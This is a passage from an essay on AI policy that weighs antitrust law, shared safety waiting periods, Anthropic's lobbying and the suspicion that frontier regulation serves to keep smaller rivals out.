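Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine cooperation on safety, because they weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the court ruled that this could not justify suppressing competition. An agreement to share a method for detecting deceptive models would probably survive a legal challenge, but an agreement to postpone a product looks much riskier.

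Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver, and Friedman suggests writing an exemption into the law that sets up shared liability. Only Congress can provide reliable protection, because customers could still sue even if the Justice Department said it didn't intend to challenge a particular plan.

A broad exemption could let AI companies agree that none of them will adopt an expensive safeguard until they all do. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of something similar, using a joint programme on exhaust fumes to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. A sensible exemption would cover testing, security and waiting periods, exclude prices and wages, and require the companies to publish what they agreed. A legal duty to wait would be simpler, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

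### Calling for a rule while carrying on

Amodei and Altman both say the industry needs common limits, and both their companies are still building more capable models. Whether calling for limits is enough depends on which duty we mean.

A factory owner might pour waste into a river, as ten other factories do, while sincerely campaigning for a law against it. If the river is already so polluted that nothing lives in it, one factory stopping may achieve little, and the campaign may be the most useful thing the owner can do. But the owner must still repair a leaking tank that could poison the workers, whether or not the other factories repair theirs.

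A frontier developer also has duties that don't depend on anyone else, such as isolating its tests, protecting its weights and monitoring its agents, and calling for a law doesn't fulfill them. The case for waiting is stronger when a developer would have to give up a whole generation of models, though Gan's simulations suggest that even a lone pause may do a lot of good if it comes early and the time goes into safety research.

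Both leaders also now say they want limits. A company in the payoff table can reasonably say that it would hold back if its rival did, but once A and B both say this in public, neither can keep citing the other's eagerness to race. They still have to deal with competition law, verification and other developers, above all those in China. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies generally lead Chinese models by no more than 6 to 12 months. A joint 60-day wait would use up only part of that lead.

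Amodei also makes a promise that doesn't depend on competitors. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The commitment would be much stronger if he said what evidence would change his mind.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is not worth it because he considers the safety standards Anthropic is setting far too low. Amodei partly concedes the point. He writes that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can influence others' safety practices without being first, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could stay a little behind the leader and keep much of its influence. A company that chooses to lead while asking everyone to slow down should at least explain why second place would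 not be good enough.

A developer's lobbying is a better test of its sincerity than its essays. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Six weeks later, Amodei published an essay calling for powers to block the training of models that lack adequate safeguards, and for a federal law that leaves states free to go further. Perhaps the company changed its position, or perhaps the essay describes what it would like and the draft what it thought Congress would pass. If a company proposes less than it says is necessary, it shares the blame with Congress when the resulting law is too weak.

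### Rules that might shut out rivals

Critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post about the June proposal, says a pause by competitors is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since that revenue would continue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

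According to Radar Digital, the White House's David Sacks made a narrower objection, that Anthropic's proposed rules could catch smaller developers because they would start at 10²⁵ calculations of training. But under Anthropic's June framework, the rules would cover a company only if it also had more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Lawfare notes that Amodei has long said rules should spare small companies that are not at the frontier.

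That exemption helps a start-up with 30 employees, but not a challenger that has just raised enough money to compete with the leaders. If audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million, but only 0.4% if it earned $5 billion. The exemption also leaves a safety gap, because a developer with little revenue and a modest budget could publish a dangerous open-weight model without being covered.

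The waiting period is less open to the suspicion that it is meant to keep rivals out. Anthropic's trial applies only to models that advance the frontier, so if a law worked the same way, a company two months behind the leaders could use its newest model immediately and catch up. A freeze that held every company at its present level, or a licence that took years to get, would be much better for the leaders.

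Companies can also use regulation in the opposite way, by supporting a weak law to head off a strict one. Hashim fears that Anthropic's draft would do this. A law that weak would hardly shut out competitors, so critics who call the company's proposals too burdensome may be reacting to different documents from those who call them too weak. Lawmakers can set the thresholds themselves and keep the parts that burden the leading companies most, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Anthropic has recommended for everyone but has not yet adopted.
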